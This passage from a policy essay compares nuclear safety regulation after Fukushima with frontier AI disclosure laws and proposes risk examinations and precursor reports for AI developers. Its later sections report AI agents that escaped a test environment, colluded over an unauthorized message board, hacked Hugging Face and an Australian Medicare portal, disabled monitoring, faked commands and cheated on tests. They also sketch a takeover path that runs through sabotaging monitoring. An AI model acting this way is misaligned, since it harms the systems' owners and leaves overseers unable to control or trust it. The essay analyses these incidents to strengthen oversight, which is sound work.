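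The tenfold rise also shows that such estimates were unstable. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced NISA, later recalculated the tsunami hazard off Fukushima as it stood the day before the earthquake. Its newer model gave a higher frequency for a wave like the one in 2011 than the conventional model did.

### How the court cases ended

Tokyo prosecutors twice decided not to indict three former executives, Tsunehisa Katsumata, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto. A citizens' review panel overruled the prosecutors, and in February 2016 court-appointed lawyers charged the three with professional negligence over the deaths of more than 40 hospital patients during the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019, and an appeal court upheld the verdict (The Standard, *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs*). Katsumata died in October 2024. On March 5, 2025,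 the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final, ending the only criminal trial over the accident (Arab News, 2025). In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, the law professor Masahide Maeda (2025) considered the outcome predictable from earlier Japanese negligence cases.

The shareholders were more successful at first. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen. *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (Yamaguchi, 2022) puts the award at $94 billion and quotes the presiding judge as saying that the executives "fundamentally lacked safety awareness". The court thought TEPCO could have made key rooms watertight in about two years (The Asahi Shimbun, *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*, 2022), which is less than the 33 months between the June 2008 meeting and the tsunami.

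On June 6, 2025, the High Court overturned the award. It reasoned that if the executives had been obliged to act on the calculation, they would have had to shut the plant down, because the wave could have come while workers were building defenses. The court therefore required evidence strong enough to justify a shutdown to everyone affected. TEPCO's two Fukushima plants supplied about 23 percent of the electricity its region needed, and fuel for replacement power cost at least ten times as much. The court held that the 2002 assessment did not meet that standard. It also found that waterproofing alone was not a realistic plan at the time for a wave several meters above the ground.

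This standard leaves little room for modest precautions. An estimate too weak to justify closing a plant may still justify installing flood doors or moving a backup generator uphill, and Japan Atomic Power did some work on uncertain evidence without shutting down. The High Court also counted in the executives' favor the fact that NISA, other utilities and the academics TEPCO consulted had not objected to TEPCO's approach. NISA's lack of objection is weak evidence about the 15.7-meter wave, because the agency had no written copy of the result until March 7, 2011.

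The High Court cleared the executives but said courts should hold nuclear company directors to a stricter standard for future accidents. The shareholders said they would take the case to the Supreme Court, according to TerraDaily.

Evacuees have sued the state over the regulator's role in the accident. JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, reports that the Supreme Court ruled 3 to 1 in June 2022 that the state was not liable. The court saw a substantial possibility that the accident would have happened even if the government had ordered defenses. That is plausible, because a wall designed for the 2008 calculation might have been highest at the ends of the site, while the real tsunami also came over the front. Eight more evacuee cases became final on January 22, 2026, according to the education ministry's list, *今回御報告する訴訟の一覧* (2026). In one of them, a Tokyo court had ruled in 2024 that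 the state was not liable for failing to use its powers, according to the Ministry of Justice's *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件*.

In September 2026, an Osaka court again followed the 2022 decision and ordered only TEPCO to pay, Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reports. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for accident damage whether or not it was at fault, so TEPCO's payments are not a penalty for ignoring an estimate.

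### Publication since the accident

Japan introduced new safety criteria for existing and new plants in July 2013. *Tsunami hazard* (2013) reports that a government safety institute had made better tsunami probability methods its top research priority to support the change. A 2012 amendment to the reactor law requires owners of reactors operating under the new rules to assess their safety periodically, report to the regulator and publish the results, including PSA findings. In 2020 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published tsunami probabilities for another stretch of coast, facing the Nankai Trough.

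A duty to publish safety assessment results does not entitle readers to a court ruling on them. In Japan, shareholders can ask a court to stop directors from doing the company irreparable harm. Some shareholders of Hokuriku Electric Power did so to try to keep its Shika nuclear plant shut, arguing that the danger of an accident was high and that restarting the plant would cost too much. The court dismissed their claims, according to the judgment published by the Courts of Japan.

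## What frontier AI developers publish and who can act on it

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have a legal duty to publish safety information, as Japan's reactor owners do. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on what these companies must disclose about catastrophic risk. None of the laws requires a company to publish a probability or creates a hearing where outsiders can dispute the company's assessment.

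### Three state laws with nearly the same text

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, came first and has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires companies to register in 2027 and to publish safety frameworks from 2028. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald.

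All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they place most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that, in a single incident, a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

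Like the term "core damage", this definition specifies how severe an event must be, but not how likely, because the laws set no numerical threshold for "foreseeable and material".

A large developer has to publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it uses outside assessors. For each new model, it also has to publish a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played. The laws do not specify how detailed these summaries must be. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that could harm security, though they generally have to describe and justify what they remove.

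Other information goes only to state officials. Every three months, developers normally send them a summary of the risks from models they use internally, which may include unreleased models. Developers also report "critical safety incidents" to them. The laws exempt both kinds of report from public records requests. The public will get only anonymized totals, starting in 2027 in California.

Most events that resemble nuclear precursors would not count as critical safety incidents. Three of the four categories require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher. If a model broke into another company's computers and nobody was hurt, its developer might not have to report the break-in.

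A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework, so the promises in it are enforceable. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Only a state's attorney general can seek the penalties for breaking these rules. For the smallest company with the full set of duties, the maximum for a first violation is:

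$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

Members of the public have much weaker rights. Developers must give them a way to get in touch but do not have to reply. Anyone can report an incident to the state, but officials are obliged to review only reports from developers. New York's regulator can add publication requirements, including ones that cover what happened after an incident, so the public may eventually learn more there.

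Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the company will check each year whether it has complied with the law's publication and safety duties. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted version of the audit report.

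An auditor could catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised to run, but the law does not require the auditor to judge whether the developer's conclusion about risk is correct. NRC staff reviewed the external hazards examinations of the 1990s in much the same way.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can comply by following the European Commission's voluntary code of practice (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

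The code comes closer than the state laws to requiring a PSA. A signatory identifies the risks, develops scenarios for how each could cause harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. But the estimates need not be numerical. The code's examples include a risk score of "moderate", a pairing of "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a percentage range multiplied by a range of damage in euros.

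Words such as "unlikely" can hide large differences in risk. One developer might use the word for a harm it expects once in 1,000 years, and another for a harm it expects once in 50 years. A reader could not tell that the second developer expects harm 20 times as often.

Signatories must also decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, leave a safety margin, and hold back any model whose risk exceeds that level. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that each company chooses its own level but cannot freely change it just before a release. Readers could compare a nuclear plant's calculated risk with a numeric safety goal. If a developer sets its tiers by what a model can do, readers have a threshold for capability but no limit on how often harm may occur.

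Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice give the European Commission's AI Office their unredacted safety frameworks and a report on each model. The code calls for them to publish summaries of these documents only where doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Some outsiders can get much more than the summaries. After a model's release, signatories are supposed to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. But signatories select the evaluators, using published criteria, and can withhold this access if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier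 one.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. An official panel of scientists can prompt an evaluation by issuing an alert. Christoph calculates that the largest possible fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed 9 billion euros, but he describes the office as short of staff. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that the office still prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with the companies. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the office, but a complaint does not start anything like a licensing hearing.

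| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk information for the public | Summaries of assessments and results | Summaries of assessments and results | Summaries, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries where necessary |
| Estimate of probability | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required under the code, in words or numbers |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Separate EU rules |
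| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
| Who can seek or impose it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

### System cards and the missing probability

Developers published safety documents before any law required them to. The most common is the system card, a report that is released with a new model and describes its abilities, behavior in tests and safeguards. Some disclosures are unflattering. *Fable and Mythos 5.2: The System Card*, a November 2026 article by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's account of a training episode in which a model gave the answer it thought its trainers expected instead of the one it believed was right.

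Anthropic has also published risk reports, which argue for an overall conclusion instead of listing test results. Its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concludes that there is a very low but not negligible risk that sabotage by Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report.

No developer appears to have published a probability of catastrophic harm for its own systems. The closest is a personal estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, about where AI is heading rather than about a particular model. In September 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*, he put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, while judging current models to be low-risk.

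Outside evaluators mostly publish what a model can do, which is only one part of a probabilistic safety assessment. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had turned the models' safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's rating of the models' hacking ability as "Critical".

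A PSA analyst would treat that result as one branch of an event tree. In an example with fictitious numbers, criminals try to use a model for a major attack 50 times a year. The safeguards fail 2 times in 100, the model can always carry out the attack, and the defenders fail to stop it 1 time in 100:

50 × 2/100 × 1 × 1/100 = 0.01 successful attacks a year.

The institute's test is relevant only to the third number. If the safeguards failed 20 times in 100, the risk would be ten times higher, but the capability test result would be the same. AI developers have a much shorter record than nuclear licensees, who could estimate many of their inputs from decades of pump tests and repair records. Attackers, unlike faulty valves, also adapt to a system's defenses. An estimate published today might therefore have an even wider range than those in the early PSAs, but readers could at least dispute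 its inputs.

### Four episodes from 2026

In July, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the break-in on July 21.

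METR added much of the detail in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Readers could not have worked this out from a system card, because the evidence was in the agents' records.

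OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards and created a way to classify such behavior. It had ample reason to do so after an attack on another company, and there is no sign that outsiders reading METR's report led to any particular change.

The second episode took longer to come to light. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government was not told until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

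SB 53 was already in force, but it would probably not have helped Australia. With no reported injuries, the breach would have counted as a critical safety incident only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report it confidentially to California's emergency services office. The law does not require developers to notify the owner of a system their model breaks into.

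By October 16, OpenAI had released 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Like precursor reports, these accounts describe failures that could have been worse. But OpenAI chose which cases to release, and outsiders cannot tell how many it left out. Nuclear licensees cannot choose which of the events behind precursor reports to disclose.

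The strongest consequence so far is a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it endangered the public and made deceptive promises about safety. He asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them. These remedies could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53, which leaves other state laws in force. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

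Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications, although they did not start the case. Boone reports that the complaint mentions the company's October disclosure that agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report on how more capable models are harder to supervise. The state began investigating after the attack on Hugging Face, which it calls "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

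The suit is only an accusation so far, but a ruling against OpenAI that relied on these documents would improve accountability. The suit may also discourage candor, since a company that had published less would have given the state less to quote. Gilbert gave a similar reason for keeping inspectors' findings out of the Reactor Safety Study. The laws set a minimum for what developers must publish, but accounts of incidents like these 19 mostly go beyond that minimum.

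### Who has to answer, and who has the data

A licensing board had to rule on New York State's objection to Entergy's cleanup costs, but no AI regulator has to rule on an objection from a citizen group, a researcher or another government that finds a flaw in a developer's risk assessment. The critic can publish the objection or take it to an attorney general or the AI Office, but either can decline to act.

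The California suit puts OpenAI before a forum that can question it and impose consequences, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires. But this took a serious incident and a state government, whereas an intervenor at Indian Point could challenge the figures without waiting for an accident.

Outsiders have better access to data than nuclear critics in one respect, because they can test a released AI model themselves, while nobody outside a utility can run its reactor to see how often a pump fails. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 25 test scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The share of runs in which agents cheated ranged from 0.8 percent for one OpenAI model to 62.8 percent for one of Google's.

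Such tests do not cover models that a company uses only internally, or show how well its monitoring works. The Hugging Face attack began inside one of OpenAI's own evaluations, and the agents that disabled monitoring were ones it had deployed internally. METR was able to study the record of what the 1,200 agents wrote and did, which is the closest equivalent to the Entergy files that New York's experts used. OpenAI lists independent reports among the steps it took after the attack, which suggests that METR needed the company's consent for access.

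## Adapting plant self-examinations and precursor reports to AI developers

METR's investigators arrived only after the Hugging Face attack. To get every developer to look for weaknesses beforehand, a regulator would need a standing demand like the NRC's 1988 letter to licensees. It would also need a way to learn from near misses, like the precursor program. Researchers have already proposed many parts of such a system.

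### Proposals to calculate AI risk

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a version of PSA for AI systems in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. An assessor lists a system's capabilities, knowledge and tools, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor then traces paths from these features to possible harms, and from harms back to features, and places the likelihood and severity of each harm in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude. A workbook combines the results into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands because an AI model, unlike a pump system, has no separate parts with known failure rates, and it may fail in new ways.

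*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) aims for finer numerical estimates. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, analysts using this method choose typical scenarios, use past data to estimate the harm without AI, and ask experts how much a model with a given test score would change each step of a scenario. A computer then draws many random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for yearly damage. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, suggest that developers do such modeling, independent experts audit it, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

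Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider limits on risk more principled than limits on what a model can do, but call current AI risk estimates highly unreliable. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help choose capability limits, but never as the sole basis for a decision.

In a safety case, the developer argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a specified setting. A sample case in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets the objective that a system have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Wisakanto and colleagues object that a developer arguing for safety may define the setting too narrowly, and that one false claim can invalidate the whole argument. The 1988 letter avoided part of this problem because it asked licensees to find weaknesses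 in their plants rather than to argue that the plants were safe.

A more basic objection is that PSA assumes analysts can list the failures in advance. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses two other methods instead of fault trees and event trees to study the risk of losing control of AI. One is used to find unsafe instructions within a system of controls, and the other to find danger that builds up through ordinary variations in work, without any single failure.

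Nuclear practice has influenced other proposals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes researchers who draw on the NRC's powers, nuclear liability law and the industry's incident reporting. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) draws on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biology, and would have developers define in advance which events count as incidents.

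### What a regulator could ask

In one workable design, the regulator would first choose a list of harms, because *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds it unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify. The regulator could base the list on the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. Every developer would examine the same scenarios so that readers could compare the answers. Each developer would also add any scenarios that its own systems made more likely, list those it had rejected, and explain why it rejected them. The examination would cover models in testing and internal use, since the Hugging Face attack began in a test.

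For each scenario, the developer would name the initiating event, list the safeguards that would have to fail, and give the evidence that each one works. It would look for anything two safeguards share and estimate how often the harm would occur. Staff would also describe what they actually do when an alarm sounds, which would catch some of the gradual dangers that event trees miss.

Unlike the NRC in 1988, an AI regulator could define "vulnerability" before anyone had results. A weakness would be a vulnerability if any of these were true:

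- One fault, account, person or decision could disable two or more safeguards in the same scenario.
- The developer relies on a safeguard that no outsider has tested in realistic conditions.
- The safeguard has failed in a real event, and the developer has not shown that the repair works.
- Fixing the weakness would cut the scenario's estimated frequency by at least half.

Only the last test needs numbers. Some nuclear licensees dropped a similar test, arguing that their total risk was small, but AI developers' total risk is too uncertain to support that argument.

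**Review.** The regulator would assign the reviewers and exclude any organization that also advises the developer. The 22 experts at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues were concerned about this conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that accreditation bodies can certify the competence of outside test laboratories. Reviewers would publish their own estimates beside the developer's. They would also need enough time. Sandia had six months to check the Indian Point study, while METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

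**Publication.** The workshop participants favored publishing general findings and giving sensitive details only to trusted bodies. Some thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to share than its input values. But the flaw New York found at Indian Point was in two inputs, so the developer would publish its inputs and their sources along with the structure. It could withhold methods of attack and the details of weaknesses it had not yet fixed. Qualified challengers could see withheld material under a protective order, as parties to NRC hearings sometimes can.

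**Updates.** Unlike the nuclear licensees, an AI developer would have to revise its answer when it built a much more capable model, when a new kind of attack appeared, or when a test or incident contradicted an assumption. The workshop participants generally preferred these triggers to a fixed schedule alone. A yearly deadline would still help catch slow changes.

Anyone could challenge a submission by identifying a doubtful input, a missing scenario or a shared fault and giving reasons. The developer would have 60 days to answer in public. An independent panel would then rule on any challenge that could change the list of vulnerabilities or the order of fixes. It would consider alleged errors together, since the Pilgrim case showed that testing them separately can miss their combined effect. The law would protect developers that disclosed a weakness in good faith, as some workshop participants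 proposed, but not those that left it unrepaired.

### An invented submission

Suppose that Northfield, an invented company, examines a scenario in which AI agents escape from an internal test and disrupt an essential service, such as a hospital network. The example uses the state laws' threshold for severe harm, and all its figures are fictitious.

| Step | Best estimate | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
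| Agents make a sustained attempt to leave the test environment | 20 a year | 10 to 40 a year | Records of past tests |
| Isolation fails | 5 in 100 | 1 to 25 in 100 | Attacks staged by outsiders |
| Monitoring and staff do not stop the agents in time | 20 in 100 | 10 to 40 in 100 | Unannounced drills |
| Agents get into an essential service | 10 in 100 | 2 to 50 in 100 | Expert judgment |
| The service's defenders do not prevent severe harm | 1 in 100 | 0.1 to 10 in 100 | Expert judgment |

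The first step is the initiating event. Multiplying the best estimates gives:

20 × 5/100 × 20/100 × 10/100 × 1/100 = 2 in 10,000 a year.

The tops of the five ranges are 2, 5, 2, 5 and 10 times the best estimates. If every input were at its top, the result would be 1,000 times higher, or one severe accident every five years. If the errors are independent, some should cancel out. With the type of curve nuclear analysts commonly use, the combined range extends this far each way:

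e^√[(ln 2)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 10)²] = about 30 times.

Northfield therefore reports a range of about 7 in a million to 6 in 1,000 a year. It also reports the figure of one in five years, because experts who are too optimistic about one step may also be too optimistic about the others.

The reviewers then find a shared fault. In half of the ways agents could break out, they would gain an administrator account that also controls the alerts. Monitoring would then fail more often than the drills suggested:

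(1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 20/100) = 60 in 100.

This triples the estimate to 6 in 10,000 a year. Northfield publishes both figures, with the reason for the change, and its planned fixes:

| Vulnerability | Planned fix | Frequency after this fix and those above it |
|---|---|---|
| One account controls both isolation and alerts | Separate the accounts within 30 days | 2 in 10,000 a year |
| Staff on call have no clear duty to stop a test | Pause tests automatically after a serious alert, so that monitoring fails 5 times in 100 | 0.5 in 10,000 a year |
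| Nobody has tested how well a hospital network could contain the agents | Hold a joint exercise within six months | No change until the exercise provides evidence |

The two inputs based on expert judgment are the least reliable, but they do not affect the comparison between the first two fixes. If the true chance of getting into an essential service were five times the estimate, so would every frequency in the last column be, and separating the accounts would still remove two-thirds of the risk.

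### A precursor report on the Hugging Face attack

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for detecting near misses in AI. Under a precursor reporting system, a developer would report any event in which an AI system got past a safeguard and further failures could have led to severe harm, even if nobody was hurt. Staff and users could also report events, because automated monitors miss many of them. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

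A neutral body would write the precursor reports. The workshop participants pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

The July 2026 attack would make a good first case because its warnings are well documented. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving messages for one another in May on an internal server that supplied software. By May 26 some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed unauthorized access around that time. Agents took control of the server in late June. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After the server failed on July 4, staff took it offline and blocked the flaws they knew about. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents got out through another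 flaw the next day.

| Barrier | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on the models | OpenAI had disabled or reduced them for the test | Absent |
| Response to earlier warnings | Staff made repairs but resumed testing within days | Failed |
| Isolation from the internet | Agents got around it on July 8 | Failed |
| Detection by OpenAI | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the break-in ended | Failed |
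| Hugging Face's defenses | Agents gained administrator-level control of part of its system, and the company disclosed an intrusion on July 16 | Partly failed |
| The agents' own aims | Most wanted to learn how the test was scored | Limited the harm |

The last row is the most worrying, because nobody designed the agents' narrow aims as a safeguard. A precursor analyst would have to estimate how likely another group of agents is to pursue a more damaging aim. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents by how far agents knowingly exceeded their limits and how much they tried to hide it. Such ratings could show whether more damaging aims are becoming more likely.

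Severe harm would have required at least three more things to go wrong. The agents would have had to do something more destructive, Hugging Face would have had to fail to remove them, and organizations that use its platform would have had to miss the damage until it was too late. Suppose, purely to show the arithmetic, that the chances are 1 to 10 in 100, 5 to 50 in 100 and 1 to 10 in 100:

Lowest: 1/100 × 5/100 × 1/100 = 5 in a million.

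Highest: 10/100 × 50/100 × 10/100 = 5,000 in a million.

The lowest figure would make the attack a precursor on the NRC's scale, and the highest would make it a significant precursor. There is no record that could narrow this range, so the table of barriers is more informative than the score.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), one of the investigators wrote that, compared with similar misbehavior six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to AI taking over. She thought the next steps might be a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, sabotage of its monitoring, recruitment of newer models, and growing control as the company handed over more work. Her informal score describes progress along this path, not the probability of a takeover. If agents had four steps left and a 1 in 10 chance of completing each, their chance of completing all four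 would be 1 in 10,000. A precursor report would give the evidence for each step separately.

Analysts also need reliable records. Cotra reports that in about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents pretended to run one command while running another. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR wants for outside investigators, including the ability to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behavior.

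The report would also record causes that other developers could check for. In one case from May, an agent began attacking the server after OpenAI unintentionally gave it an impossible task that required files it could not reach. The AI version should go further than the NRC's reports by requiring every developer to answer publicly whether the same failure could happen in its own systems.

Precursors can also serve as a check on the estimates in a submission. At OpenAI, agents escaped their limits in late June and again in July, and nobody stopped them in time. If Northfield had the same record, its estimate that monitoring fails 20 percent of the time would imply only a 4 percent chance of two failures in a row. Northfield would have to find out whether its estimate was too low or the two failures had a common cause.

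### Objections and replies

AI developers have no stock of failure data comparable to the nuclear industry's, and testing cannot fully replace it. If a safeguard holds in 300 realistic tests, an analyst can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about 1 time in 100. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. But developers could still find weaknesses without precise estimates, just as nuclear licensees did not need a precise core damage frequency to notice doors that a flood could force open. Precursor reports would also build up a record of incidents, especially if the program pooled them across all developers, as the NRC's did across all plants.

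*Developers replace their models within months.* A three-year examination like the one in 1988 would be useless for AI. But much of the analysis would outlast a model, because isolation, monitoring and staff procedures belong to the company. Two different models took part in the Hugging Face attack, and the same weak controls failed to stop either. For the steps that depend on the model, Buhl and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how much improvement a safety case will allow for, and preparing a new one once a system exceeds that amount. An examination could use the same rule. Reviewers would still struggle to keep up, and the workshop participants warned that AI risk modeling is already short of resources.

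*Adversaries adapt.* Suppose that a safeguard stops 98 of every 100 independent attempts to misuse a model. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64 percent.

If someone who beats a safeguard shares the method, the safeguard may stop hardly anyone until the developer repairs it, so a fixed failure rate is misleading. The developer should instead estimate how long a safeguard lasts before someone beats it and how long a repair takes, and revise both estimates after every successful attack. The estimates would still be weak, which is a good reason to require that outsiders test the safeguards by attacking them, regardless of the calculated risk.

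*Safeguards fail together.* Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, though an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Measuring the connection between every pair of inputs quickly becomes impractical, because a risk model with n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for five inputs and 45 for ten. The rule about shared faults avoids most of this work. Northfield's reviewers needed only to notice that one account controlled two safeguards, and the company could fix that without agreeing on how often it would matter.

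*Developers will produce the estimates that suit them.* Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk limit gives companies a reason to make their estimates artificially low. The nuclear record supports this concern, since licensees' figures for serious inspection findings were far below the NRC's. Publishing the reviewers' estimate alongside the developer's would expose such gaps, but not show who was right. Developers could also leave out awkward scenarios. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of unwelcome knowledge in Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima accident. The regulator should therefore require developers to submit any internal estimate higher than the one they publish. Such a rule would have covered TEPCO's calculation of a 15.7-meter wave.

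### Which parts need numbers

| Part of the design | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Listing scenarios, safeguards and shared faults | None |
| Challenging an omission or an untested safeguard | None |
| Listing which barriers failed in an incident | None |
| Deciding which weakness to fix first | Rough estimates |
| Ranking incidents and following trends | Rough estimates, made the same way each time |
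| Deciding whether a system's total risk is below a limit | Reliable estimates |

Rough estimates are often enough for choosing between fixes, because two analysts can disagree about the total risk and still rank the fixes in the same order. Showing that a developer meets a risk limit requires much stronger evidence. Direct evidence for Buhl and colleagues' sample objective of 1 in 10 million a year would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event, so a developer could support it only with a chain of estimates like Northfield's. The top of Northfield's range is about 900 times the bottom. A regulator could begin with the examinations and precursor reports and postpone any binding limit until the estimates had a track record.
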